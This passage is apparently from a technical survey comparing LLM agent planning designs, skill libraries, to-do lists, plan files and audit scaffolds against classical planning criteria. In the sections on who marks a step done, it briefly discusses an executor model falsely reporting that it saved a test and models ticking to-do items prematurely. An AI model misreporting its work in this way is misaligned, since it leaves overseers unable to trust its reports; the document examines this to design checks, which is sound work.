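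Katz and colleagues argue that a program added to reject invalid steps might also be used to generate the steps, without calling the model at every node. They propose having the model write the search functions as code. A person describes the problem, GPT-4 writes a successor function and a goal test in Python, and the person reports any errors until both functions are correct. An ordinary search program then uses them to search for a solution.

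Writing the code for the Game of 24 took an average of 2.2 exchanges with the model. A game has at most 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states, few enough for a simple breadth-first search. The search solved all 1,361 solvable games in the collection and correctly found no solution for the remaining one. It took between 2 and 7 seconds in total, depending on which version of the model's code it used. A single call to GPT-4 took about 7 seconds.

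Katz and colleagues also estimated how many calls the other designs would need. Let *b* be the number of candidates per state, *L* the depth, *T* the number of passes and *m* the number of states that Tree of Thoughts keeps in each round. With *b* = *m* = 5, *L* = 3 and *T* = 10, the estimates for one game are:

| Design | Formula | Calls per game |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | bmL | 75 |
| RAP | LT + bLT | 180 |
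| LATS | 2LT + bLT | 210 |

The comparison favours problems with simple rules. For the crosswords, Katz and colleagues gave their program ten possible answers to every clue, always including the right one, while Tree of Thoughts had to generate its own. Checking a step can also be much easier than generating it. The shop's tests can reject a bad patch, but nobody can use them to list all possible patches. For such open-ended work, a model that proposes a few plausible steps may be the only practical successor function.

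Code that a model writes can be wrong too. Cao and colleagues replaced most of the human feedback with automatic tests, such as checking that a goal test rejects the list [24, 1]. In Blocksworld, several models wrote a function that let the robot arm pick up a second block while still holding the first, which made the first block vanish from the state. The models often corrected this error after testing. With the tests, GPT-4o's functions solved every problem in four of the five domains and an average of 93% in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. GPT-4o averaged between two and six calls per domain. Passing the tests does not prove that a function is sound or complete, so the researchers checked every solution separately.

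Breadth-first search becomes too slow on large problems, so *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) also has the model write the heuristic as code. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) aims to prove that a model's program solves every problem in a domain, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In the experiments in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), soundness was important for performance, but completeness was not always necessary.

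### GATS

Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, keep the tree search but try to avoid asking the model about the results of actions. Their program predicts the next state from the first of three sources that is confident enough:

1. Operators with preconditions and effects, like those of STRIPS.
2. Statistics from earlier runs, which give the most frequent effect of each action.
3. A language model, whose prediction the program stores for reuse.

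The program assigns a predicted state a value of 10 / (d + 1), where *d* is the shortest predicted distance to the goal, or 0 if it cannot find a route. It uses a formula much like the one in RAP and LATS to choose which action to examine. It also merges duplicate states, so it would store 4 and 6 only once no matter how it reached them.

On 100 artificial tasks with dead ends and limited resources, GATS succeeded every time, LATS in 92% of runs and ReAct in 64%. GATS made no model calls while planning, and LATS averaged 37 per task (a second table in the same paper gives about 60). In another test with 12 kinds of task, the success rates were 100% for GATS, 88.9% for LATS and 23.9% for ReAct.

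Williams and Nowicki acknowledge that the comparison favours GATS. They supplied operators for every action, so the first source answered every question, while LATS relied on Llama 3.2, a fairly weak model. A baseline that used the same kind of distance calculation without tree search also scored 100%. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that a planner with accurate operators does well.

The second source is more relevant to agents without operators. With the operators switched off and statistics supplied from runs on similar tasks, GATS still succeeded every time. But the formula for these statistics does not depend on the current state, so in the repair example it would predict the same result for `run_tests` before and after the patch.

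### Models trained to reason at length

When Tree of Thoughts and LATS were published, models wrote fairly short reasoning. Liu and colleagues contrast tree search, which leaves the model unchanged, with training that builds reasoning strategies into the model's weights, as in DeepSeek-R1. A model trained this way can try an equation, reject it and start again within a single output. The program then stores no tree, and the model itself makes any comparison between alternatives.

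The older results are mixed on whether an external tree would still help. Yao and colleagues found little benefit where GPT-4 already did well. A simple version of the method raised its score from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82% to 83% on questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning. On the Game of 24, however, the tree helped the better model more, raising GPT-4's score from 4% to 74% and GPT-3.5's from 3% to 19%. Search may be less necessary with a stronger model, but such a model may also supply better candidates and ratings. The GATS comparison does not settle the question, since Llama 3.2 is not a model of this kind.

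### After the search

Once they have chosen a branch, most of these programs keep only an answer or a list of steps and discard the rest of the tree, including the rejected options and the scores. If the chosen patch later fails, the executor cannot look up the second-best patch. GATS keeps its graph from one planning step to the next partly for this reason. RAP's output contains the predicted state after each step. Hao and colleagues do not add an execution monitor, but one could compare those predictions with what happens, much as PLANEX checked its kernels.

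The ratings below are for the Game of 24 version of Tree of Thoughts, the Blocksworld version of RAP, and GATS with operators supplied. LATS is rated as an agent that tries its actions directly in the task environment:

| Criterion | Tree of Thoughts | RAP | LATS | Thought of Search | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct structure | met by code | met by code | left to the model | met by code | met by code |
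| Goal condition | left to the model | met by code | met by code | met by code | met by code |
| Action model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | met by code | met by code |
| Step structure | met by code | met by code | left to the model | met by code | met by code |
| Choice by foresight | met by code | met by code | left to the model | met by code | met by code |
| Control | absent | absent | left to the model | absent | absent |
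| Monitoring and revision | absent | absent | left to the model | absent | absent |

Foresight counts as "met by code" when the program compares predictions and acts on the comparison, even if a model makes those predictions, as in Tree of Thoughts and RAP.

LATS gets much the same ratings as ReAct because its tree records actions the agent has already tried, and any plan for later actions is in the model's thoughts. The model's score for a branch may include a forecast of how the branch will turn out, or may only sum up how it has gone so far. If LATS searches in a copy of the environment and the agent then carries out the best branch in the real one, that branch becomes a stored plan, and the ratings for distinct structure, step structure and foresight change to "met by code".

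The other four designs resemble a classical planner without an executor. Williams and Nowicki describe carrying out each action before planning the next, but their pseudocode continues from the predicted state and returns a finished list of actions. It never checks whether an action had the predicted effect.

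## Skill libraries compared with planning operators

In most of the designs described so far, only the language model can predict what an action will do. A skill library seems like a natural place to store that knowledge, since it holds procedures that an agent can reuse. The classical planner STRIPS could also save a finished plan for reuse as a macro-operator, which has preconditions and effects like any other operator. Skills in language-model agents usually lack preconditions and effects that a program can use.

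### Voyager's library

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe an agent that plays Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools from them. It builds up its library one task at a time:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. The program searches the library and puts the five most relevant skills in the model's input.
3. GPT-4 writes a function for the task in JavaScript. The function can call others that are already in the library.
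4. The program runs the function in the game and collects any errors, along with messages such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks".
5. A separate GPT-4 call judges from the agent's state whether the task is complete. If it isn't, GPT-4 revises the function, for up to four rounds.
6. If the task is complete, the program stores the function.

The search in step 2 compares texts. When the program stores a function, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, GPT-3.5 suggests how to solve it. The program combines this suggestion with feedback from the game and finds the five skills with the closest descriptions. The search does not check whether the agent has the materials that a skill needs.

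The functions can partly make up for this. One function for crafting a stone shovel first checks for cobblestone and sticks and gets more if there are too few, so it can run in more situations than a fixed sequence of actions. But the search uses only the function's description, not the code that contains these checks.

Wang and colleagues also ran Voyager without the library. Both versions made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs. Iron tools took an average of 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 29 without it. The only run that reached diamond tools had the library. On four new tasks in a new world, the averages were 18 to 21 rounds with the library and 26 to 36 without. Three runs of a 2023 model are weak evidence, but the library seems to have helped most on later tasks, where new skills could build on old ones.

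The library also depends on the judgement in step 5, which was sometimes wrong. For example, the model did not recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Such a mistake only discards a good function, whereas judging a failed task to be a success would add a faulty one to the library.

### Skills in files

Many coding agents now keep skills as files of instructions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format that the company later published as an open standard. A skill is a folder containing a file called `SKILL.md`, which begins with a name and a description. A skill for the repair example could be:

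```
---
name: regression-test
description: Writes a test for a reported bug. Use before fixing any bug.
---
1. Write a test that reproduces the customer's complaint.
2. Run it and confirm that it fails.
3. Leave the test uncommitted, so that it can go in with the fix.
```

(A change is uncommitted until someone records it in the project's version history.)

According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the agent loads a skill in up to three stages. At startup, the name and description of every skill go into the system prompt, taking about 100 tokens per skill. If the model judges that a description matches the user's request, it reads the skill's instructions. These may refer to further files, which the model reads only if it needs them, or to scripts, which add only their output to the context window. An agent can therefore have many skills installed without filling its context window, whereas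 project instruction files take up room in every session.

Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* lists a few settings that a `SKILL.md` file can also contain in Claude Code. With `paths`, the skill loads automatically only when the agent is working on files whose names match a pattern. With `disable-model-invocation`, Claude Code blocks the model from starting the skill, so only the user can start it. Code enforces both conditions, but they cover only file names and who may start the skill. An author can list required software under `compatibility`, but Claude Code does nothing with that field. No field records what will be true after the skill has run.

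A model can read a skill's instructions and still not follow them. Anthropic says that when a skill seems to stop working, its text is usually still in the input and the model is using other approaches. For behaviour that must happen every time, the company recommends hooks, which are commands that the scaffold runs at set points.

### How a planner derives a macro-operator

When STRIPS saves a plan as a macro-operator, it works out the conditions for using it from the operators in the plan. Fikes and colleagues get these conditions from the triangle table, which records what each step needs and which earlier step supplies it. For a macro-operator with two steps, *a* followed by *b*, the calculation comes down to:

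```
needs:     Pre(a) ∪ (Pre(b) − Add(a))
adds:      Add(b) ∪ (Add(a) − Del(b))
deletes:   (Del(a) ∪ Del(b)) − adds
```

This assumes that *a* does not delete a fact that *b* needs. If it does, the sequence can never run. For `patch` followed by `verify`, the result is:

```
needs:     {located} ∪ ({test, patched} − {patched})  =  {located, test}
adds:      {verified} ∪ {patched}                     =  {patched, verified}
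deletes:   {verified} − {patched, verified}           =  { }
```

Running `patch` and then `verify` requires `located` for the first step and `test` for the second. The pair does not require `patched` beforehand, because `patch` adds it. Although `patch` deletes `verified`, `verify` adds it back.

In the opposite order, the pair would need `located`, `test` and `patched`, and it would delete `verified`.

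STRIPS can also use part of a macro-operator. In one example, it needed only two of the facts that a seven-step macro-operator produced, so it cut the macro-operator down to the three steps needed to produce them. It can also start partway through a macro-operator if the facts that the later steps need are already true.

Replacing particular objects with variables takes more care. A saved plan might push one box to one place and a second box to another. If the planner later used the same box for both, its predicted result would have that box in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues' program therefore adds a condition that the first box stays where it was put only if the second box is a different one.

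STRIPS was tested with and without macro-operators on a series of five problems about moving a robot and boxes between rooms. Macro-operators cut planning time from about 14 minutes to under 5 on the fourth problem, but only from 7 minutes to 6½ on the third. The fifth problem needed an 11-step plan, which STRIPS could find only with macro-operators.

The macro-operator inherits any faults in the operators, such as the assumption in `verify` that the tests always pass. The evidence for each function in Voyager's library is instead that it has run in the game at least once and appeared to work. This shows that the function can succeed, but not which conditions it needs to succeed again.

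### Choosing and combining skills

| | Macro-operator | Voyager skill | `SKILL.md` skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | sequence of operators | program | instructions, sometimes with scripts |
| Conditions for use | derived from the operators | checks inside the program, if any | mostly the author's description |
| Effects | derived from the operators | described in English | described in English, if at all |
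| Selection | planner looks for missing facts that it adds | program compares descriptions | model reads the description |
| Test before storage | none beyond the derivation | one run that a model judged successful | none required |

Suppose the agent has located the discount bug but has not written a test. A planner would not apply the macro-operator for `patch` and `verify`, because `test` is false. It would first look for a way to make `test` true. Now suppose an agent has a skill for the same two steps, described as "Fixes a bug and checks the fix. Use once the cause is known." The description matches the situation, so the model may well load the skill, patch the code and run the old tests, which all pass, without any check that a test for the bug exists.

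Two skills can also be fine separately and conflict when used together. Besides `regression-test`, the agent might have this one:

```
---
name: clean-patch
description: Fixes a bug in the code. Use once the cause is known.
---
1. Discard all uncommitted changes, including new files.
2. Edit the code.
3. Run all the tests.
```

The first skill leaves the new test uncommitted, and the second then deletes it. The agent edits the code and runs the old tests, which pass as they did before the repair. If the skills were written as planning operators, discarding the changes would delete `test`, and a planner would find that `verify` was no longer applicable. Nothing in the two skill descriptions indicates a conflict. A model that has read both files could notice it and save the test first, but a program has no list of preconditions and effects to compare.

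### Supplied and self-written skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much file-based skills help on 87 tasks, ranging from office work to software engineering, by testing 18 combinations of model and scaffold with and without skills. The skills contained general expertise, not solutions to the tasks, and the task instructions did not name the skills. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, perhaps because models already know more of the relevant procedures there.

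On three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before starting the task. The changes in pass rate, in percentage points, were:

| Agent | Supplied skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to skills that the agent never found while solving the task, effort that went into writing skills instead of solving, and errors stated confidently. These agents wrote down procedures before trying them, whereas Voyager stores a function only after it seems to have worked. Similarly, when Claude Code's `/verify` skill has to find out how to launch an application, it can record the steps that worked. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against storing procedures that have already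 succeeded.

Supplied skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases the researchers examined, a skill prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better approach that the model would have taken on its own, or sent the agent to a tool it could not debug. They attribute all three problems to skills that present one procedure as "correct" without stating its limits. They propose that skill writers state when a skill applies and include a simpler fallback. That would bring skills closer to having preconditions, although a model would probably still have to judge whether they held.

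The benchmark does not directly test whether skills work well together. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer. Conflicting instructions could be one reason, but the tasks may also have differed in other ways. The researchers also did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain may have come from the longer input. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that SkillsBench tasks have changed between versions, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

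In these tests, each task came with skills chosen for it, so finding the right one was fairly easy. An agent in everyday use has to choose from whatever is installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a way to measure the difference, but so far describes only the benchmark's design.

### Procedures that the program steps through

A program can also keep track of a procedure for the model. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2026) describes ProcLLM, a system that does this with a hierarchical task network. The program replaces a large task with the subtasks of the first method that matches its name. Methods have no preconditions. The program then gives the model one subtask at a time. When the model requests a check, another model call evaluates whether a condition written in English is true, such as whether the notes contain a suitable flight. The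 program moves on only if the answer is yes.

The researchers tested ProcLLM on 43 travel requests with GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Without a task network, it never chose a correct outbound flight. With a handwritten network, it chose one in 81% of cases and completed both flights and the hotel in 40%. On the harder Blocksworld problems, its success rate was 70% with a handwritten network and below 5% without one. ProcLLM also did better with networks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro than with none, but results were mixed when these were compared with the handwritten networks.

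However, the baseline was unusually weak. Without a network, GPT-oss-120b could get stuck reading the same two files repeatedly until it ran out of steps. Hsiao and colleagues reduced this looping in Blocksworld by adding note-taking to the stated goal. Some of the improvement may therefore come from breaking the loop rather than from knowing how to solve the problem. The experiment also does not separate the benefit of the procedure's content from the benefit of having a program enforce its order.

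### A stock of possible steps

A skill library corresponds to the set of operators in a planning problem. It contains things the agent could do, most of which may be irrelevant to the current task. It does not contain the current goal or a plan that selects and orders skills to reach it.

An individual skill can still contain a plan, as a recipe does. When the agent loads `regression-test` for the discount bug, the skill's three steps become a plan for part of the repair. A macro-operator can likewise be one step in a new plan or the whole plan for the current task.

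The first column below applies to either kind of library before the agent has selected anything. The Voyager column applies once GPT-4 has written a function for the current task, and the Claude Code column applies once the model has loaded a skill with ordered steps.

| Criterion | Library alone | Voyager | Claude Code with a skill | ProcLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct structure | absent | met by code | met by code | met by code |
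| Goal condition | absent | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model |
| Action model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model |
| Step structure | absent | met by code | left to the model | met by code |
| Choice by foresight | absent | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model |
| Control | absent | met by code | left to the model | left to the model |
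| Monitoring and revision | absent | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model |

A collection of macro-operators would differ from the first column only in its action model, which would be met by code.

Voyager's rating for control applies to the new function, not to the skills the search retrieves, which GPT-4 can ignore while writing that function. If the function calls a stored skill, that skill runs exactly as written.

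## To-do lists, plan files and memory files in coding agents

A skill library stores procedures for tasks in general, but coding agents also keep text about their current task, such as a list of remaining steps, a plan in a file, or notes on what they have found. This text has to outlast the model call that produced it, and it can become false as the work goes on, so it matters where the text is stored, who updates it, and on what evidence.

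### What a to-do tool stores

A to-do tool lets the model write a list in a fixed format that a program can read. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a small scaffold with a tool of this kind, which has the same name as the one in Codex, `update_plan`. Each item has the text of a step, a status (pending, in progress or completed) and a second wording of the step for display. Once the agent has found the discount code, the first two items might be:

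```
{ "content":    "Find where the discount is calculated",
  "status":     "completed",
  "activeForm": "Finding where the discount is calculated" }

{ "content":    "Write a test for an order of exactly $100",
  "status":     "in_progress",
  "activeForm": "Writing a test for an order of exactly $100" }
```

The program does little with this data. When the model sends a new list, the program replaces the old one. Before each turn, it adds the current list to the model's input, with a reminder to keep the list up to date. If no list exists on the first turn, the program instead reminds the model to write one before doing anything else. If the agent edits `pricing.py` while the test is still the item in progress, the list has no effect on the edit.

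Claude Code's older tool, `TodoWrite`, stores the same three fields, according to Anthropic. The company later split that tool into separate ones for creating, updating and reading tasks, so the model can change one task without sending the whole list again. An update can also record that one task blocks another, using the fields `addBlocks` and `addBlockedBy`. For the repair, the model could record this:

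```
1  Find where the discount is calculated
2  Write a test for an order of exactly $100     blocked by 1
3  Fix the comparison                            blocked by 1
4  Run all the tests                             blocked by 2 and 3
```

This has the same structure as the partial-order plan for the repair. It also avoids the mistake in the LLMCompiler graph, because a task can wait for another without using its output. But unlike a causal link, "blocked by 2" doesn't record which fact task 2 is supposed to make true. If someone deletes the test file after the model has marked task 2 completed, task 4 stays unblocked.

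A program can calculate which tasks are blocked. For example, the task tool in Docker's agent software reports a task as blocked until every task it depends on is done. The model can still act on a blocked task unless the program also refuses the corresponding action, for instance by rejecting edits to `pricing.py` while the task of patching that file is blocked.

Anthropic now provides Claude Code's to-do tools by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic says newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Developers need to turn the tools on for these newer models only if their own software reads the list, for example to show users the agent's progress.

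### How long the text lasts

A list in the transcript is at risk whenever the scaffold shortens the transcript to save room. Fan and colleagues' scaffold avoids this by storing the list separately and inserting a fresh copy each turn. When it summarises old turns, the list is unaffected. But it holds the list only in the program's memory, so the list disappears when the run ends. Files last longer:

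| Text | Location | After the scaffold shortens the transcript | In a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in a thought | transcript | lost unless the summary includes it | lost |
| To-do list in Fan and colleagues' scaffold | program's memory | still in the input | lost |
| Plan file | disk | intact, but the agent may have to reread it | intact, but the agent has to find and read it |
| `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` | disk | intact | the scaffold loads it at the start |

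A summary can also carry a plan forward. Fan and colleagues prompt the model to summarize the goal, the work done, the work pending and the next step. The model therefore rewrites the plan with each summary and can accidentally omit a step.

### Plan files

OpenAI recommends a plan file for longer work. *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)*, the `PLANS.md` file in the repository of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, requires a written plan for work that involves several steps or files, or that is expected to take more than about an hour. The plan must be a self-contained specification, with all the necessary file paths, commands and definitions, that a novice could follow to produce working, observable behaviour. During the work, the agent must move from one milestone to the next without asking for instructions and keep certain sections of the plan up to date.

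These requirements suit a reader with no memory. If the first session ends halfway through, a new one can start with an empty transcript and continue from the file. A forum user's reconstruction of the template, *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, has sections for progress, surprises, decisions and outcomes, though Gemini supplied part of its text. The discount bug is too small to need such a plan, but one in this style could look like this:

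```
# Give the discount on orders of exactly $100

Purpose
  A customer who spends exactly $100 pays the discounted price.

Progress
  [x] Find where the discount is calculated (pricing.py, line 12)
  [ ] Write a test for an order of exactly $100
  [ ] Fix the comparison
  [ ] Run all the tests

Surprises
  The invoice code calculates the discount separately.

Decisions
  Fix both places, or invoices will show the wrong price.
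```

This plan holds more than a to-do list does. Its stated purpose is a proper goal condition because anyone can check it without knowing which steps the agent took. The agent can use the section on surprises to note anything the plan did not cover. However, the agent decided to fix both places but added no step for the invoice code, and only a reader, not a program, can notice the mismatch.

There is little public evidence on how people use such files. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) screened 36,710 GitHub projects and found only 85 plan files in ten repositories, 77.6% of them in one repository. The files most often contained implementation steps, file locations, and notes on testing. Most appeared in only one commit (a saved change to the project's history), which suggests, according to the study, that they were records of particular tasks rather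 than documents that people maintain. An agent could still have revised a file many times before that commit. The sample also excludes plans that their owners deleted or kept private.

### Plans, rules and records

`PLANS.md` contains standing rules for writing plans, and the plan for a particular task goes in a separate document. Another standing file often points to `PLANS.md`. For example, in a guide to modernising old code, OpenAI suggests adding a section to `AGENTS.md`, the project instructions that Codex reads, with an instruction to consult `PLANS.md`. In the Agents SDK repository, OpenAI also asks the agent to explain why in its response if it deliberately skips the plan for a complex task.

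`CLAUDE.md` plays a similar role to `AGENTS.md` in Claude Code. Developers often call such files memory, and use the same word for an agent's notes on its progress. Their contents are of three kinds:

| Kind | Example | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Next, write a test for an order of exactly $100." | when the agent has done the step or no longer needs it |
| Standing rule | "Write a failing test before changing the pricing code." | when the team changes its practice |
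| Record | "All tests passed after the edit to `pricing.py`." | it stays true of the past but may no longer describe the present |

One file can contain all three. On a to-do list, the completed items are a record and the rest are a plan. Progress notes are usually records that end with a next step. The differences matter when an agent rereads old text. Yesterday's note that all tests passed is still true, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests if a colleague has since changed the code. In a classical planner, the `patch` operator would delete `verified`, but nothing automatically deletes the sentence from a notes file.

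Records can be useful even when a program writes them without any selection. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. One agent could write its own notes, helper programs and other files. Another also had a complete log of every action and result, which it could search with code. With GPT-5.5, the scores were:

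| | Files kept between calls | Files erased after every call |
|---|---|---|
| Without the log | 24.0% | 19.9% |
| With the log | 41.2% | 40.7% |

Erasing the agent's own files lowered the score by about four points without the log and by almost nothing with it. The files included saved game boards and code, so the four-point drop does not measure the value of written plans. Still, the agent with the log did well even though the only plans kept from one call to the next were short summaries that the scaffold saved in the log with each action. With a good log, a model can apparently work out much of what it needs again.

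### Who marks a step as done

Each kind of system has its own way of deciding that a step is finished:

| System | What marks the step as done | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner during search | code | the facts that the operator adds |
| PLANEX | code | the current facts, which some other component has to supply |
| To-do list | the model that did the work | whatever the model takes as sufficient |
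| LongHorizon-Harness | a manager model | a separate auditor's inspection |

A classical planner's state update predicts a step's effects and doesn't show that the step worked. An agent updates the status in a to-do list after acting, so the status can reflect what happened. But the same model does the work and sets the status, and the tool doesn't require evidence for the change. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, Claude marks a task completed when the task finishes successfully, so Claude judges whether it succeeded.

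Some scaffolds use code to monitor the agent, but they do not check its actions against its plan. Fan and colleagues' program checks Python files for errors after most edits. It also sends a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. These checks compare an action with general rules or with earlier actions. They cannot detect that a test file has disappeared after the model has ticked off its to-do item, because nothing connects the item to the file.

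Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, separate doing the work from checking it. Their scaffold stores a task state made up of requirements, files produced and facts discovered, and marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The work then proceeds in rounds:

1. A manager model reads the task, the state and earlier audit reports. It writes a contract for one subtask, with a goal, acceptance criteria and limits on what may change.
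2. An executor, such as Claude Code, carries out the contract in a fresh context and reports on the result.
3. An auditor, also in a fresh context, inspects the files or the screen with read-only tools and compares them with the contract.
4. The manager updates the state from the audit. It then writes the next contract, ends the task or asks the user for help.

The executor's report alone is not enough to mark an entry complete. If the executor falsely reported saving the test, the auditor could look for the file and find it missing. The manager would then leave the entry pending and write another contract for the test. If the program detects that the auditor has changed any relevant files, that audit cannot be used to mark an entry complete.

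The auditor doesn't rely on the executor's transcript, but by default it uses the same model as the executor, so both could make the same mistake. For example, an auditor that checked only an order of exactly $100 would approve the faulty patch that changes `100` to `99`.

With Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus model, the scaffold passed 80.7% of the 114 computer tasks in WeaveBench, compared with 51.8% for Claude Code alone using the same model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 12 of 34 desktop tasks with the scaffold, compared with 7 in an ordinary setup. The scaffold used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. The auditor accounted for 19% to 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark.

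Ma and colleagues measured these gains for the whole arrangement. They did not compare it with a version that lacked only the auditor, so fresh contexts or the stored state could account for much of the improvement. Their case studies show what the stored state can add. In one, the task was to repair a spreadsheet formula and document the errors before and after. Claude Code alone changed the spreadsheet before it finished documenting the original errors. With the new scaffold, the missing documentation remained a pending requirement, so the next executor completed it before making the repair.

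### When a list helps

Fan and colleagues compared runs with and without their to-do list on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects. They used three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and one model from Mistral:

| Model | Success without list | Success with list | Cost per task without list | Cost per task with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
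| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

The list nearly doubled the weakest model's success rate. The two strongest models' success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points, while their costs fell by about 30% and 32%. Only the weakest model's change in success rate was statistically significant, so the small drops may be due to chance.

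To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label each turn of each run as locating code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix, or something else. Human annotators agreed with about 94% of the labels they checked across both benchmarks. Without the list, the weakest model often stopped early. Its median run lasted 5 turns, and 69% of its runs ended before it had edited any code. With the list, its median run lasted 40 turns, and 28% of its runs ended without an edit.

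The strongest models had the opposite problem. The list shortened the median run from 108 turns to 74 for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for the Mistral model. Most of the lost turns were checks after the agent had edited the code, so the list's main effect was to make the agents stop earlier. One plausible explanation is that models treat unfinished items as a cue to continue and a fully ticked list as a cue to stop. If so, because the model ticks the items itself, a premature tick could end the checking too soon.

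The 120B model fits neither pattern. Its costs went up, and the share of its runs that ended without an edit rose from 16% to 24%. The experiment also removed the tool, the instructions for using it and the reminders together. Repeated reminders to keep working might have helped the weakest model as much as the steps on its list. The next section covers experiments that test reminders more directly.

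A smaller experiment found more harm than help. Szeider (2025), in *CP-Agent*, built an agent for constraint programming, in which the programmer describes the conditions a solution must satisfy and a solver searches for one. Its optional to-do tool stores a priority for each item as well as a status, and allows only one item to be in progress. The program never shows the list again, because the transcript keeps every earlier update. Szeider ran Claude Haiku 4.5 three times on each of 40 problems, with and without the tool:

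| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy problems | 59 of 60 runs solved | 60 of 60 runs solved |
| 20 hard problems | 52 of 60 runs solved | 45 of 60 runs solved |

On the easy problems, the tool roughly tripled the tokens used and doubled the time. On the hard ones, it helped with three problems and hurt on five. Three of those five went from three successes to none. One was the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, where the agent used more than four times as many tokens with the list as without it. Another was a basketball schedule, where it used about a quarter as many. The agent may have stopped too early on the schedule, as Fan and colleagues' results might suggest. Szeider's explanation is that keeping the list sometimes distracts the agent. With three runs per problem, some of the changes could also be random.

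The tasks also differ. Szeider's agent writes a single program and gets quick feedback from the solver, so it has less to keep track of than an agent searching a large project. Neither experiment supports giving every agent a to-do list.

### Plan mode

Claude Code and Codex both have a plan mode, in which the agent may read files and ask questions but is not supposed to change the code. The agent writes a plan and can start editing once the user approves it. The approval step is the easiest part for a program to enforce, since it can refuse edits until the user agrees, but after approval the plan is only advisory.

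In 2026, developers disagree about how useful plan mode still is. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends it as the easiest and most effective way for most Codex users to plan. Plan mode lets the agent gather information and ask clarifying questions before it writes any code. *Planning Mode in Practice* (2026), a practitioner's guide to Codex, advises skipping plan mode for a well-specified change to one file, and using it when the requirements are unclear or the change affects at least three files or the architecture. For work expected to take more than two hours, it recommends a full execution plan.

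Anthropic maintains that newer Claude models can keep track of their steps without a to-do list. If so, making them write one adds delay and expense. Fan and colleagues' results partly support this argument for doing without plans. The strongest models they tested were no more accurate with a list, but the list made them cheaper to run. Those models are weaker than the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

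Both arguments can be right, because plan mode, unlike a to-do list, lets the user clarify the request before the agent edits any code. Suppose the shop's owner asks for the discount on orders of 100 dollars or more without saying whether shipping counts toward the total. An agent that remembers its steps better still doesn't know what the owner wants. It can ask before the first edit, and a written plan gives the owner a chance to notice a wrong assumption. When the request is clear and the change is small, as in the original discount bug, the user can review the finished patch instead. Neither experiment on to-do lists tested this benefit, since no user was present to answer questions or correct a plan.

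### Ratings

In the table below, "to-do list" means a list that the scaffold stores and shows to the model, and "plan file" means a file that the agent has written and read. The same ratings apply to the document from plan mode once the user has approved it. The columns for rules and records cover files that contain only rules or only records.

| Criterion | To-do list | Plan file | Standing rules | Records | LongHorizon-Harness |
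|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct structure | met by code | met by code | absent | absent | met by code |
| Goal condition | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | absent | left to the model |
| Action model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model |
| Step structure | met by code | left to the model | absent | absent | left to the model |
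| Choice by foresight | left to the model | left to the model | absent | absent | left to the model |
| Control | left to the model | left to the model | absent | absent | left to the model |
| Monitoring and revision | left to the model | left to the model | absent | absent | left to the model |

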